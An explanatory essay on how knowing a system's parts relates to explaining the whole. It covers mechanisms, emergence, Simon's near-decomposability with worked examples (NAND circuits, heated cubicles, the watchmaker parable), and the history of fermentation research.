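# Near-Decomposability and the Gap Between Knowing Parts and Explaining Wholes

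## What separates knowing the parts of a system from explaining the whole?

Scientists often explain how a thing works by identifying its parts, finding out what each part does, and showing how the parts act together to produce the behaviour of the whole. Much of biology and engineering relies on this method. But a complete list of parts, with a correct description of each, may still not explain how the whole behaves. Philosophers of science, biologists, neuroscientists and, more recently, researchers who study artificial neural networks have all had to ask when knowing the parts is enough to explain the whole.

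### Four gates, two circuits

A small electronic example contains most of the problem. A NAND gate is a device with two inputs and one output, each of which carries either 0 or 1. Its output is 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 in every other case. Take four of these gates, G1 to G4, and two outside signals, A and B. There are many ways to connect them, and two of the ways are these:

| Gate | Its inputs in the exclusive-or circuit | Its inputs in the gated latch |
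|---|---|---|
| G1 | A and B | A and B |
| G2 | A and G1 | A and G1 |
| G3 | **B** and G1 | **G4** and G1 |
| G4 | G2 and G3 | G2 and G3 |
| Output of the whole | G4 | G3 |

The circuits differ only in where one reads the output and in one connection. One input of G3 comes from B in the exclusive-or circuit and from G4 in the latch.

In the exclusive-or circuit, G2 gives 0 only when A is 1 and B is 0, and G3 gives 0 only when B is 1 and A is 0. G4 gives 1 whenever G2 or G3 gives 0. The output is therefore 1 when the two signals differ and 0 when they match. When computers add two binary digits, they use this function to get the last digit of the sum.

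The gated latch is a basic memory element. TAMS's *D-type latch with NAND gates*, a teaching page from the University of Hamburg, explains how it works. A is the clock signal and B is the data. While A is 1, G1 outputs the inverse of B and G2 outputs B, which forces G3 to the value of B and G4 to the opposite value. When A falls to 0, G1 and G2 both output 1, whatever B does. A NAND gate with one input at 1 inverts its other input, so G3 now inverts G4 and G4 inverts G3. The two gates hold each other's values, and G3 keeps the value B had when A fell.

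| A | B | Exclusive-or output | Latch output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | the stored bit |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | the stored bit |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The circuits' behaviour differs in kind, because the present inputs always determine the output of the exclusive-or circuit but do not always determine that of the latch. If both of the latch's inputs start at 1 and A drops to 0 before B does, the output stays at 1. If B drops first, the output ends at 0. Both sequences finish with both inputs at 0, so an observer who looked only at the present inputs could not predict the output.

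Suppose someone has the four gates in a bag and knows exactly how each responds to every input. This person has a parts catalogue, which lists a system's parts and what each one does, but not how they work together. The catalogue is true and complete as a list of parts, but it is the same for both circuits, so it cannot explain why one adds and the other stores.

### Mechanisms, components and organisation

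In philosophical terms, the bag of gates lacks a mechanism. Definitions of the term multiplied in the decade after 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the most widely accepted one is deliberately minimal. It holds that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it.

The phenomenon is the behaviour of the whole that someone wants to explain, such as storing a bit or making a protein. It has to be identified first, because only relevance to the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. An engine's intake valve belongs both to the mechanism that turns fuel into motion and to the one that makes the engine noisy, but an investigator interested in the noise will attend to quite different facts about the valve. The choice of phenomenon reflects the investigator's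 interests, but whether the valve contributes to the chosen phenomenon is a matter of fact.

The philosophers Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, define a component as a part whose activities contribute to the behaviour of the mechanism as a whole. The plastic case around a latch is a part of the device but not a component, because it plays no role in storing the bit. In one common test for components, an experimenter changes the part and looks for a change in the whole, then sets the whole to work and looks for a change in the part. Povich and Craver accept passing this test as sufficient evidence but do not require it, because some components fail it. The walls around the pistons of an engine do not change while the engine runs, yet the engine needs them. And where two parts duplicate each other's work, an experimenter can disable either one without affecting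 the whole.

Organisation is how the parts are positioned and fitted together, the order and speed of their activities, and how they influence one another, for example through feedback. In the latch, the decisive piece of organisation is the loop between G3 and G4. The loop also changes G3's role. G3 responds to any given pair of inputs in the same way in the exclusive-or circuit and in the latch, but in the first it picks out one of the two cases in which the inputs differ, and in the second it is half of a memory. A catalogue of parts can therefore record every part's activity correctly and still omit its role, which depends on the rest of the system.

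Explanations of this sort are constitutive, meaning that they reveal the inner workings of the thing that shows the behaviour. Etiological explanations instead trace its causal history, as when a doctor cites smoking to explain a case of lung cancer. A constitutive explanation can fall short in two ways. The parts catalogue lists the components but omits their organisation. What the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a purely phenomenal model describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs but nothing in between. The gas law is an example, since it states that a balloon expands when heated but omits the reason, which is the motion of the molecules. The table of outputs for the latch is another. A good explanation need not contain every detail. It only has to convey some information about the underlying mechanism, and a longer description is not always better.

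### Wholes that are only sums

Some properties of a system do not depend on how its parts are organised. The mass of a sand pile, for example, is the sum of the masses of its grains, so the pile is an aggregate with respect to mass. The four gates are also an aggregate with respect to mass, but what they compute together is not a sum of what each gate computes.

In *Aggregativity* (1997), the philosopher William Wimsatt turned this contrast into a test by setting four conditions that a property must meet if the whole is to be nothing more than the sum of its parts. The conditions concern swapping parts, changing their number, taking the whole apart and reassembling it, and linearity.

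Mass meets the swapping condition, since two grains of sand can change places and the pile weighs the same. The four gates are all alike, so an engineer could also exchange G2 and G3 and the exclusive-or would still work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement that organised systems fail all of the conditions is therefore too strong on this point. But the result depends on what counts as a part. If the circuit is divided into two halves, G1 with G2 and G3 with G4, the halves cannot change places, because one takes three connections from outside and the other takes two. Wimsatt allows that a property may meet the conditions under one decomposition of the system and fail them under another, and that it may meet them to a greater or lesser degree.

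The other conditions separate the two cases more sharply. Removing a quarter of the sand removes a quarter of the mass, but removing G4 from the exclusive-or circuit does not leave three quarters of an exclusive-or. Scattering the pile and sweeping it together again leaves its mass unchanged, however the grains fall. Reassembling the gates restores their old behaviour only if every connection goes back where it was, and one misplaced connection is enough to turn the circuit into the latch.

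Linearity means that the parts make separate contributions that add up, as masses do. A NAND gate with inputs *x* and *y* is not additive, because its output, 1 − *xy*, contains a product. When G3 outputs 0, G4 outputs 1 whatever G2 outputs, but when G3 outputs 1, G4 inverts G2's output. G2 therefore makes no fixed contribution that could be added to G3's.

In a later paper, Wimsatt concedes that the four conditions may not be fully independent. He also warns that investigators easily mistake organised systems for aggregates, because almost any smooth relationship looks like a straight line over a small enough range. A model built on that approximation will be additive even though the phenomenon is not. The division between the two types of whole is also not sharp. Povich and Craver treat the aggregate as the limit a mechanism approaches as its organisation goes to zero, and they point out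 that many mechanisms, from steam engines to nerve impulses, rely on sums as well as organisation.

### Emergence and the limits of inference

Every mechanism is literally more than the sum of its parts, and philosophers call this organisational emergence. Povich and Craver give the example of two stacked toothpicks, which can catapult a raisin although neither can do so alone. The latch's ability to store a bit is emergent in the same way, because no single NAND gate in it can store one. Wimsatt argues that this kind of emergence is compatible with reduction, the explanation of a whole by its parts, and he thinks it is what most scientists mean by "emergence".

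Epistemic emergence is an investigator's inability to predict the behaviour of a whole from what they know of its parts. The investigator may have missed a relevant variable or may not know how the variables interact, or the calculation may be too hard for the human mind and the available tools. The latch is epistemically emergent for the person who has only the bag of gates, but not for someone who knows how the gates are wired and can derive the latch's behaviour in a few lines.

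Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, was interested in systems that are hard to explain even when we know how their parts are connected. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) does not formally define a complex system, but roughly describes it as one with "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". The whole is more than the sum of the parts in a practical sense, because its properties are not trivial to infer even given the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. Simon concluded that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist". Such a person believes that the parts and their interactions determine everything about the whole, but studies the whole in its own terms because inferring its properties from the parts is too hard.

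Simon held to this position for decades. In a 1996 chapter, quoted in the blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013), he endorsed a "weak" form of emergence, on which scientists build nearly independent theories for each level of complexity and then bridging theories to connect them. On his account, near-decomposability makes this independence possible. In a nearly decomposable system, parts within a subsystem are strongly coupled, meaning that the state of one strongly affects the others, while the coupling between subsystems is weak but not zero.

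Knowing the parts thus fails to explain the whole for different reasons in the case of the gates and in Simon's complex systems. The person with the bag of gates does not know how they are organised, but could find out by tracing the connections. Someone studying a complex system in Simon's sense may know every connection and still be unable to work out what follows from them. More data of the same type would not help much. They would need a way to group the parts, or to leave most of them out, so that the inference becomes manageable.

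Some philosophers defend a stronger, ontic kind of emergence. In the version that Povich and Craver describe, a whole has properties that its parts, their activities and their organisation cannot sufficiently explain, even in principle. The usual candidates are life, consciousness and the capacity of thoughts to be about things. Povich and Craver are suspicious of the idea and insist that sharing a name with the two ordinary kinds of emergence lends it no support. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, describes the target cases less drastically, as higher-level things and features that depend materially on lower-level ones at the same moment yet appear to have some autonomy in what they are and what they cause. The dispute bears more on metaphysics than on everyday cases where a list of parts leaves a behaviour unexplained. In those cases, missing organisation and difficult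 inference are the causes to check first, and the failure alone is no evidence of ontic emergence.

### Levels of description

Going from a latch to its gates, or from a gate to its transistors, means going from a whole to its parts. In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr drew a different distinction, between three descriptions of the same system. The computational level specifies what function the system computes, the algorithmic level gives the procedure for computing it, and the implementation level gives the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. For the latch, the computational description is that the output copies B while A is 1 and otherwise keeps its last value. The algorithmic description is that two gates turn the data into a pair of opposite signals, which then set a loop. The physical machinery is made of transistors, and TAMS gives the transistor counts. A NAND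 gate in CMOS, a standard chip technology, needs four transistors, so the latch needs sixteen. A latch that uses inverters and electronic switches instead of NAND gates needs only eight, or ten if it must also produce an inverted clock signal.

So different machinery can perform the same function, and one set of gates can perform two functions, as in the exclusive-or circuit above. Marr held that the computational level is independent of the details of implementation. Others insist that judging a computational explanation also requires looking at the mechanisms beneath it, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

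In an artificial neural network, a unit is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and usually passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The output is its activation. Weights are the strengths of the connections, and training adjusts them until the network performs well. Units are arranged in layers, each of which feeds the next. Most language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. It may correspond to a single unit or occupy a subspace, a set of directions in the network's activity that can involve many units. A circuit, in this field, is a set of connected components that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. They often test such a proposal by ablation,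 which means removing or silencing a component to see what changes. Neuroscientists call the same operation on a brain a lesion.

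## What makes a system nearly decomposable, and what follows if it is?

Simon thought the grouping that makes a complex system manageable often exists already. His 1962 article defined a hierarchic system as one made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, down to a lowest level that the investigator chooses. The definition does not require any subsystem to have authority over another. Cells, tissues and organs form a hierarchy in this sense, and so do words, sentences and paragraphs.

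Hierarchy makes a system easier to analyse when the system is also nearly decomposable. According to Simon, each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others over a short period. Over a long period, the others affect it "in only an aggregate way", so a summary such as an average is enough to account for their influence, without the details of what happens inside them.

### Two rooms with two cubicles each

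Simon's illustration was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. In a small numerical version, cubicles A1 and A2 share one room, and B1 and B2 share the other. Heat flows between any two cubicles in proportion to their temperature difference. The coupling is 1 per hour between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 per hour between cubicles in different rooms.

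| Coupling per hour | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | **1** | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | **1** | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | **1** |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | **1** | – |

The large entries lie in two square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside them is small. Simon called such a table a nearly decomposable matrix and wrote ε (epsilon) for the upper limit on the entries outside the blocks. Here ε is 0.01.

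If *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the coupling between cubicles *i* and *j*, the temperature of cubicle *i* changes at the rate Σ *r<sub>ij</sub>*(*T<sub>j</sub>* − *T<sub>i</sub>*), summed over the other three cubicles. Each of the four equations contains all four temperatures, but the equations for differences in temperature are simpler. The difference between A1 and A2 shrinks at a rate of 2.02 per hour, as does the difference between B1 and B2, because each cubicle moves towards its roommate at a rate of 1 and towards the two cubicles next door at 0.01 each. The gap between the two rooms' average temperatures shrinks at only 0.04 per hour. A difference that shrinks at rate *k* is e<sup>−*kt*</sup> times its initial value after *t* hours, so differences inside a room halve about every 20 minutes, while the gap between the rooms takes about 17 hours to halve.

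Suppose the cubicles start at 30, 10, 8 and 0 degrees. The room averages are then 20 and 4, and the building average is 12.

| Temperature in degrees | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| After 2 hours | 19.56 | 19.21 | 4.69 | 4.54 |
| After 2 hours, if no heat crossed between rooms | 20.18 | 19.82 | 4.07 | 3.93 |
| After 100 hours | 12.15 | 12.15 | 11.85 | 11.85 |
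| After 100 hours, if no heat crossed between rooms | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |

After two hours, someone who had ignored the other room would be wrong by about 0.6 degrees in each cubicle, which illustrates the first proposition. After 100 hours, the error would be nearly 8 degrees. But predicting the temperatures at that point requires only one number per room, its average starting temperature. Had the cubicles started at 40, 0, 4 and 4 degrees, the temperatures after 100 hours would have been the same, because the room averages would have been the same.

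If the coupling between the rooms rises from 0.01 to 1, all the temperature differences shrink at the same rate, 4 per hour. After half an hour the temperatures are 14.44, 11.73, 11.46 and 10.38 degrees. A1 and A2 still differ by 2.7 degrees, while the room averages differ by 2.2 degrees. The rooms never settle internally before the building as a whole does, and an investigator could pair A1 with B1 just as well as with A2.

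The rooms are no longer useful parts, but the building is no harder to understand than before. Because the couplings are equal, the difference between each cubicle's temperature and the building's average shrinks at a rate of 4 per hour, whatever the other cubicles' starting temperatures. A system with strong couplings of many different sizes could not be simplified either by dividing it into parts or by comparing each element with the overall average.

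### What Simon and Ando proved

The building is one case covered by a theorem about linear systems, in which each variable changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the variables. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed that a nearly decomposable linear system behaves like a combination of two simpler systems: a set of independent subsystems and an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem.

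*Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (Yu, Delvenne and colleagues, 2020) restates the theorem for Markov chains, systems that jump between states with fixed probabilities. For any required accuracy, there is a time *T* and a level of coupling between blocks weak enough for two approximations to hold. Up to *T*, one can treat the blocks as separate. After *T*, one can replace each block with its total and recover the details from fixed proportions within the block.

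The building illustrates the reasoning behind the theorem. If no heat could cross between the rooms, each room's average temperature would stay constant, so the system would have one rate of exactly zero for each room. The rates vary continuously with the couplings, so a slight leak between the rooms can move these zeros only slightly. One stays at zero because the building loses no heat, and the other becomes 0.04. The rates inside the rooms start at 2 and hardly change. Both propositions depend on this wide gap between the fast and slow rates.

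Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, used the theorem to analyse computers that run several programs at once, and described four stages that such a system passes through. First the subsystems move towards their own internal balance, and then they reach it. Next the whole system drifts while the proportions inside each subsystem stay roughly constant, and finally the whole comes to rest. Weaker coupling lengthens the period when the subsystems have settled but the whole has barely moved, because it delays the drift without slowing the subsystems. The scheme extends to any number of levels. Courtois also describes an extension by Ando and Franklin Fisher to systems in which one subsystem strongly affects another, provided the reverse influence is weak.

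How weak the coupling has to be depends on how quickly the blocks settle. If the partition between A1 and A2 insulated almost as well as the wall between the rooms, room A would leak heat before it had settled, and the same ε of 0.01 would be too large. The theorem also needs a single time *T* that suits every block, so the slowest block must settle before the leakiest one has lost much. Yu and colleagues see little reason to expect such uniformity to arise by itself in large and varied networks.

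One proposed local measure, severability, scores a single group of states at a time. It uses walkers that move at random through the network and averages two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the chance that a walker that starts in the group is still there after a given time. The second measures how little the positions of the walkers that stay depend on where they started. Groups may overlap, and some states may belong to no group.

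The team tried this on a standard model of a power network made of three copies of a smaller network, joined by a few extra links. Replacing one copy with a single variable hardly changed the simulated behaviour of the rest, but replacing an arbitrarily chosen group caused large errors. The right grouping was known in advance, since the model's designers had built it from copies. Still, the comparison shows that one can test whether a proposed grouping matches the real parts, because a bad grouping gives bad predictions.

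### How large the error is

Knowing that the approximation works when coupling is sufficiently weak is of little use to someone with a particular system and a particular ε. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the approximation's accuracy to three things: ε, the maximum coupling between blocks; the blocks' conditioning, or how sensitive their own behaviour is to small changes in their numbers; and their indecomposability, or how far each block is from splitting into smaller blocks. The error is of order ε (*Near complete decomposability*, 1997), so halving a weak coupling roughly halves the error if the blocks stay the same. Courtois also derived a procedure for estimates in ε², which reduce the error further.

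Suppose the building is changed so that heat can cross between the rooms only through a gap between A2 and B1, with coupling *c*. If each room is treated as having a single temperature, the difference between the rooms should shrink at rate *c*. The exact long-run rate is 1 + *c* − √(1 + *c*²). For *c* = 0.04 this is 0.0392, so the simple prediction is about 2 per cent too fast. Halving *c* to 0.02 roughly halves the error, to about 1 per cent. The error arises because A2, next to the gap, stays slightly cooler than the rest of its room and so passes on less heat than it would at the room's average temperature. Adding the next term, to give *c* − *c*²/2, removes almost all of the error.

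Mistakes in measuring the weak couplings can do more harm than the approximation itself. Stewart (1990), in *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, found that the long-run behaviour of such chains is quite sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. For example, a walker who leaves group A and group B with the same probability, 0.01 per step, spends half the time in each group in the long run. If the true probability for B is 0.02, the walker spends two thirds of the time in A. The same error of one percentage point would hardly affect a forecast for the next few steps. The aggregate model needs few numbers, but they are the smallest ones in the system and often the hardest to measure.

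### Finding the blocks

Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems make up a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems, but he argued that they are common in nature. In chemistry, for example, covalent bonds have typical energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for hydrogen bonds. Setting ε just below the strength of a covalent bond separates matter into molecules. Economies fit less well. The price of most goods depends mainly on a few other prices and some overall averages, but consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors, so Simon had to treat it as an exception.

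Even where blocks exist, they may be hard to see. If the table of couplings listed the cubicles in the order A1, B1, A2, B2, the large entries would be scattered and the two rooms would no longer appear as blocks. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, observes that the matrices of real complex systems are usually not in block form, and proposes sorting the interactions by order of magnitude. The strongest links define the lowest-level groups. Each group is then treated as a single point, and weaker links join these points into larger groups. The investigator decides where one order of magnitude ends and the next begins, based on knowledge of the field and the accuracy the problem requires. The number of levels therefore depends partly on the investigator, although the couplings themselves are facts about the system.

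### The two watchmakers

Simon used a parable to explain why such a special arrangement should be common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts each, and customers keep interrupting them by phone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora first builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but when he is interrupted, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

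Suppose the probability *p* that the phone rings while either man is adding a part is 0.01. Simon compared the two men by multiplying three ratios. For each watch, Hora has to complete 111 assemblies and Tempus only one. Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption and Hora about 5, a ratio of 20. Tempus finishes only about 44 attempts in a million, while Hora finishes nine in ten, so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each completed assembly. The product, 1/111 × 20 × 20,000, is about 3,600, and Simon gave Hora's advantage as roughly 4,000.

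An exact count gives about half that. Let *E<sub>n</sub>* be the expected number of additions needed to finish an assembly of *n* parts, including the interrupted ones. To finish *n* parts, a watchmaker must first get to *n* − 1 and then add one more, and with probability *p* he has to start again. Hence *E<sub>n</sub>* = *E<sub>n−1</sub>* + 1 + *pE<sub>n</sub>*, which works out as

*E<sub>n</sub>* = ((1 − *p*)<sup>−*n*</sup> − 1) / *p*.

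Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions to finish a watch. Hora needs 10.6 for each assembly and 1,174 for a watch, so Tempus needs about 2,000 times as many. Simon's figure is too high because he counted five parts for every attempt Hora makes. An interrupted attempt uses five on average, but nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten.

| Chance of interruption per part | Additions per watch, Tempus | Additions per watch, Hora | Hora's advantage |
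|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | about 2,000 |

The factor of two matters much less than the choice of *p*. When interruptions are rare, Hora is slower because he has to join his subassemblies together, and he breaks even at about one interruption in 5,000 additions. So the parable favours hierarchy only where unfinished things often break. Simon did not take his number seriously, but he thought it understated the advantage, since large assemblies probably form even less easily in nature than the model assumes.

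Simon gave a second example, in which partial feedback saves far more work. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar would need only about 500. Simon was unsure whether the watches or the safe was the better model of evolution. The watchmakers know the order in which the parts go together, whereas the burglar has to search for the right combination.

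### Does evolution work like a watchmaker?

The parable assumes that Hora's subassemblies hold together without the rest of the watch. Simon argued that complex forms appear much sooner if there are stable intermediate forms like these to build on, but the calculation cannot show that such forms exist in any given case.

A system's parts may also interact differently now than they did when the system formed. Subassemblies that were once independent may adapt to each other until neither works alone. *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (Callebaut, 2007) reports that Wimsatt raised a similar doubt in 1974, questioning whether an organism shaped by selection still divides into the levels that mattered when its parts first came together. If it does not, the watchmaker parable can explain why a hierarchy arose without showing that the present system is nearly decomposable.

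A more basic objection is that evolution does not assemble organisms part by part. Every ancestor was a complete living thing that grew from an earlier one, and selection acted on variations of the whole organism. Callebaut mentions a related criticism by the philosopher James Griesemer, who argued that Simon's account leaves out too much of the dynamics and that the notion of scaffolding helps explain development.

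Simon later offered a reply that does not depend on assembly. In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, Simon (2002) argued that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others under ordinary mutation, crossover (the mixing of two parents' genes) and natural selection. The example of the faulty safe suggests why. Selection acts only on the whole organism. If its organs are strongly coupled, a mutation that improves one is likely to disrupt several others, so the improvement may never raise the organism's fitness. Weak coupling lets each organ improve more or less separately, just as the burglar can set one dial without disturbing the rest. The biologist Richard Lewontin called this condition quasi-independence.

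In support of the reply, Callebaut cites a 1999 simulation by Frenken, Marengo and Valente in which nearly decomposable organisms soon became fitter than the rest and displaced them. In contrast, a conference abstract in the programme of ISHPSSB (2001), a society for the history and philosophy of biology, describes models in which selection on many genes tied apparently unrelated elements together across the whole organism. In any such simulation, the modeller has to decide how genes combine to produce fitness, and that decision may determine much of the result. The reply answers the objection about assembly, but it leaves open how far the contributions of real organs to fitness can be separated. Callebaut considered the matter undecided. Whether training favours the same separation in neural networks is a further question.

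### Hierarchy in the world or in the observer

Simon suggested that hierarchies may also seem common because we overlook complex systems that lack them. People can describe and remember a nearly decomposable system because they can leave out most of its details. If some complex systems are not hierarchic, he wrote, they "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". Simon did not try to settle whether this is why the world looks hierarchic or whether we can understand the world because it is hierarchic. He believed that his evolutionary argument made the second explanation at least half the truth, so the answer depends partly on how strong the objections to that argument are.

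In the power network, the wrong grouping made the predictions worse, which shows that a grouping can be more than a habit of the observer. But that test compares a simplified model with a full one, so it can't be used on systems that nobody can model in full, and these are the ones Simon was worried about. A survey of well-understood systems would find many hierarchies whether hierarchy is common in general or hierarchical systems are just easier to understand. Better evidence would come from systems that researchers had chosen for reasons other than how well they are understood, with the couplings measured before anyone looked for groups.

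Simon also proposed a broader idea, the "empty world hypothesis", which holds that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, so a tolerable description can leave out nearly all possible interactions. For example, a system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs. If it divides into 100 subsystems of ten, an investigator needs only the 4,500 pairs inside subsystems and one number for each of the 4,950 pairs of subsystems. The total is 9,450, less than 2 per cent of the original number.

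An empty world, in which most possible links are missing, need not be nearly decomposable. In a long ring of identical cubicles, each coupled equally to its two neighbours, almost every possible link is missing, so the ring can be described briefly. But it has no natural parts, because no place on it is a better place to cut than any other.

### The right representation

Simon held that how complex a structure is depends critically on how we describe it. His example was a square of 64 letters in which the same small patterns recur. By naming each pattern once and then using its name, he could write out the whole square with 35 symbols. A structure with no such redundancy would have no description shorter than itself. He believed that most complex structures in the world are highly redundant, but that to use this redundancy "we must find the right representation".

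The building shows how much can depend on that choice. It is nearly decomposable when described by its four temperatures. It becomes completely decomposable when described instead by the difference within room A, the difference within room B, the gap between the room averages, and the average for the whole building, because none of these affects any of the others. This remains true even when the coupling between the rooms rises to 1 and the rooms themselves are useless as parts.

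In any linear system with symmetric couplings, some choice of variables removes the interactions, so finding such variables is little evidence that the system has separate parts. Yu and colleagues point out that these variables are generally hard to interpret, because each combines all the original ones. Calling a system nearly decomposable is a stronger claim, because it means that the original elements themselves fall into groups. An investigator can then examine, repair or remove a group.

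### Where small influences grow

The theorem covers linear systems, but the blog post *Simon on complexity* objects that many systems are not linear. The post calls Simon's 1962 view "decidedly pre-chaos". In a chaotic system, small differences at the start can lead to large differences later, which makes it hard to separate one subsystem's influence from another's.

Even a simple threshold can make weak coupling matter. For example, a heater in cubicle B2 might be set to switch on when the temperature there rises to 5 degrees. If no heat crossed between the rooms, B2 would warm from 0 to 4 degrees and the heater would stay off. With the coupling of 0.01, B2 reaches 5 degrees after about 3.3 hours and the heater comes on. Someone who ignored the leak would mispredict room B's temperatures from then on, even though the leak is as small as before.

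Chaos weakens the first proposition in a different way. One can still ignore a chaotic subsystem's neighbours for a while, but weakening the coupling extends that period very little. Suppose a subsystem doubles any small disturbance every second, and its neighbour disturbs it by one part in a million. After 20 seconds the disturbance is about as large as the quantity it disturbs. Making the coupling ten times weaker delays this by just over three seconds, whereas in the building, a leak ten times weaker makes the short run about ten times longer.

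The objection does not cover every non-linear system, because many behave almost linearly close to a steady state. For example, the power network's equations are non-linear, but the grouping still held when Yu and colleagues simulated them in full near the point where all the generators run in step. They list strongly non-linear systems among the remaining challenges. The blog post speculates that an accident such as a broken phone chain might determine whether an uprising takes place in a society.

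According to the same post, by 1996 Simon had come to speak favourably of the mathematics of chaos without changing his mind about near-decomposability. The two are compatible as long as an investigator doesn't rely on weak coupling alone. The investigator also has to find out how fast disturbances grow inside each part, and whether a small outside push could carry it across a threshold.

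## How do scientists find the working parts, and what if there are none to find?

Simon's theorem starts from a table of couplings, but a biologist studying a cell or a brain has no such table and often does not know what the parts are. The search has to begin with a guess. *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) examined how scientists in cell biology, genetics and cognitive neuroscience made and corrected such guesses, concentrating on two heuristics, or rules of thumb, called decomposition and localisation.

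Decomposition divides a system's overall activity into component tasks, or its structure into component parts. Localisation assigns a task to a part. For example, to explain how the heart pumps blood, we can divide pumping into squeezing the blood and stopping it from flowing back, then assign the first task to the chambers and the second to the valves. The explanation also needs the order and timing of these operations, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out when they discuss the heart in *Explanation*.

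Heuristics save effort by assuming something about the system in advance, in this case that it is nearly decomposable. According to Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, this makes them fallible and biased, because where the assumption is false they go wrong systematically rather than at random. A researcher who looks for the place where a task happens will tend to report one, even if the task is spread across the whole system.

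Research often begins with direct localisation, which credits a single component with the entire activity. If that fails, researchers try complex localisation: they divide the activity into several tasks and assign each to a different component, usually in a linear sequence. They may later find that the components also affect one another through feedback, making them an integrated system. Ylikoski defends starting with the crudest hypothesis, because a simple hypothesis can fail in only a few ways and its failure shows where to look next. Even a correct direct localisation explains little, because it identifies what produces the effect but not how. Researchers still have to explain how the component works.

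### Fermentation: from one enzyme to a cycle

In the late nineteenth century, many biologists believed that only living cells could turn sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner ground a kilogram of brewer's yeast with sand and pressed out about half a litre of juice. In *Alcoholic fermentation without yeast cells*, he reported that when he mixed the juice with a strong sugar solution, it began to give off carbon dioxide within an hour and continued for days. The juice still fermented sugar after he had filtered out every yeast cell. He concluded that the active agent was a dissolved substance, "doubtless a protein", and named it zymase.

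This was a direct localisation, because Buchner had moved the whole activity from the cell to a single enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. He had good evidence that fermentation did not need intact cells, but none that one substance caused it alone, and he admitted that he had done too few experiments to determine what the substance was. Some contemporaries suggested that many enzymes were involved. Bechtel (1986) explains in *Building Interlevel Theories* that Buchner and others rejected this suggestion because its supporters had tied it to the older belief that living matter is chemically special.

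The juice soon proved harder to explain than Buchner had thought. Its rate of fermentation dropped sharply after a few minutes. In 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young showed that zymase could not work without a second substance, a coenzyme, which withstood heat and was small enough to pass through a membrane. They also found that adding phosphate made the rate jump and then fall back, and that the extra carbon dioxide was proportional to the phosphate added. The phosphate became attached to sugar in a compound called hexosediphosphate.

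Chemists now looked for a complex localisation, a chain of intermediate substances between sugar and alcohol. They tested candidates by a rule that seemed obvious, that an intermediate must ferment at least as fast as sugar. Hexosediphosphate fermented too slowly, so Harden and Young classed it as a by-product. In 1914 Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb published a scheme centred on methylglyoxal, which contains no phosphate, and most researchers accepted it for about twenty years. But living yeast cannot ferment methylglyoxal. Chemists attributed this failure to adding the substance from outside, though they had not made a similar allowance for hexosediphosphate. Hexosediphosphate ferments slowly in yeast juice because extracting the juice destroys some crucial enzymes.

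The correction came from research on muscle, which breaks sugar down to lactic acid by almost the same reactions. Gustav Embden knew that working muscle releases phosphoric acid. He found that his muscle juice produced equal numbers of lactic acid and phosphoric acid molecules, and that adding hexosediphosphate increased the yield of lactic acid. In 1933 he proposed a pathway in which the intermediates carry phosphate. Other laboratories had already isolated two of the relevant compounds, but one discoverer thought his was a side product. Embden was partly lucky, since most of the phosphoric acid that muscle releases comes from another source.

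Embden's pathway gave the order of the reactions but did not explain what the phosphate was for. Einar Lundsgaard had found that muscles poisoned with iodoacetate could still contract without making lactic acid, and that they used up a phosphate compound when they did. Muscle therefore did not get its energy directly from making lactic acid, although most researchers had assumed it did. In 1932 Otto Meyerhof and Karl Lohmann proposed that phosphate groups carry energy from one reaction to another through the molecule ATP, which becomes ADP when it gives up a phosphate. They had no balanced equations for the individual steps, but other researchers supplied these by 1939.

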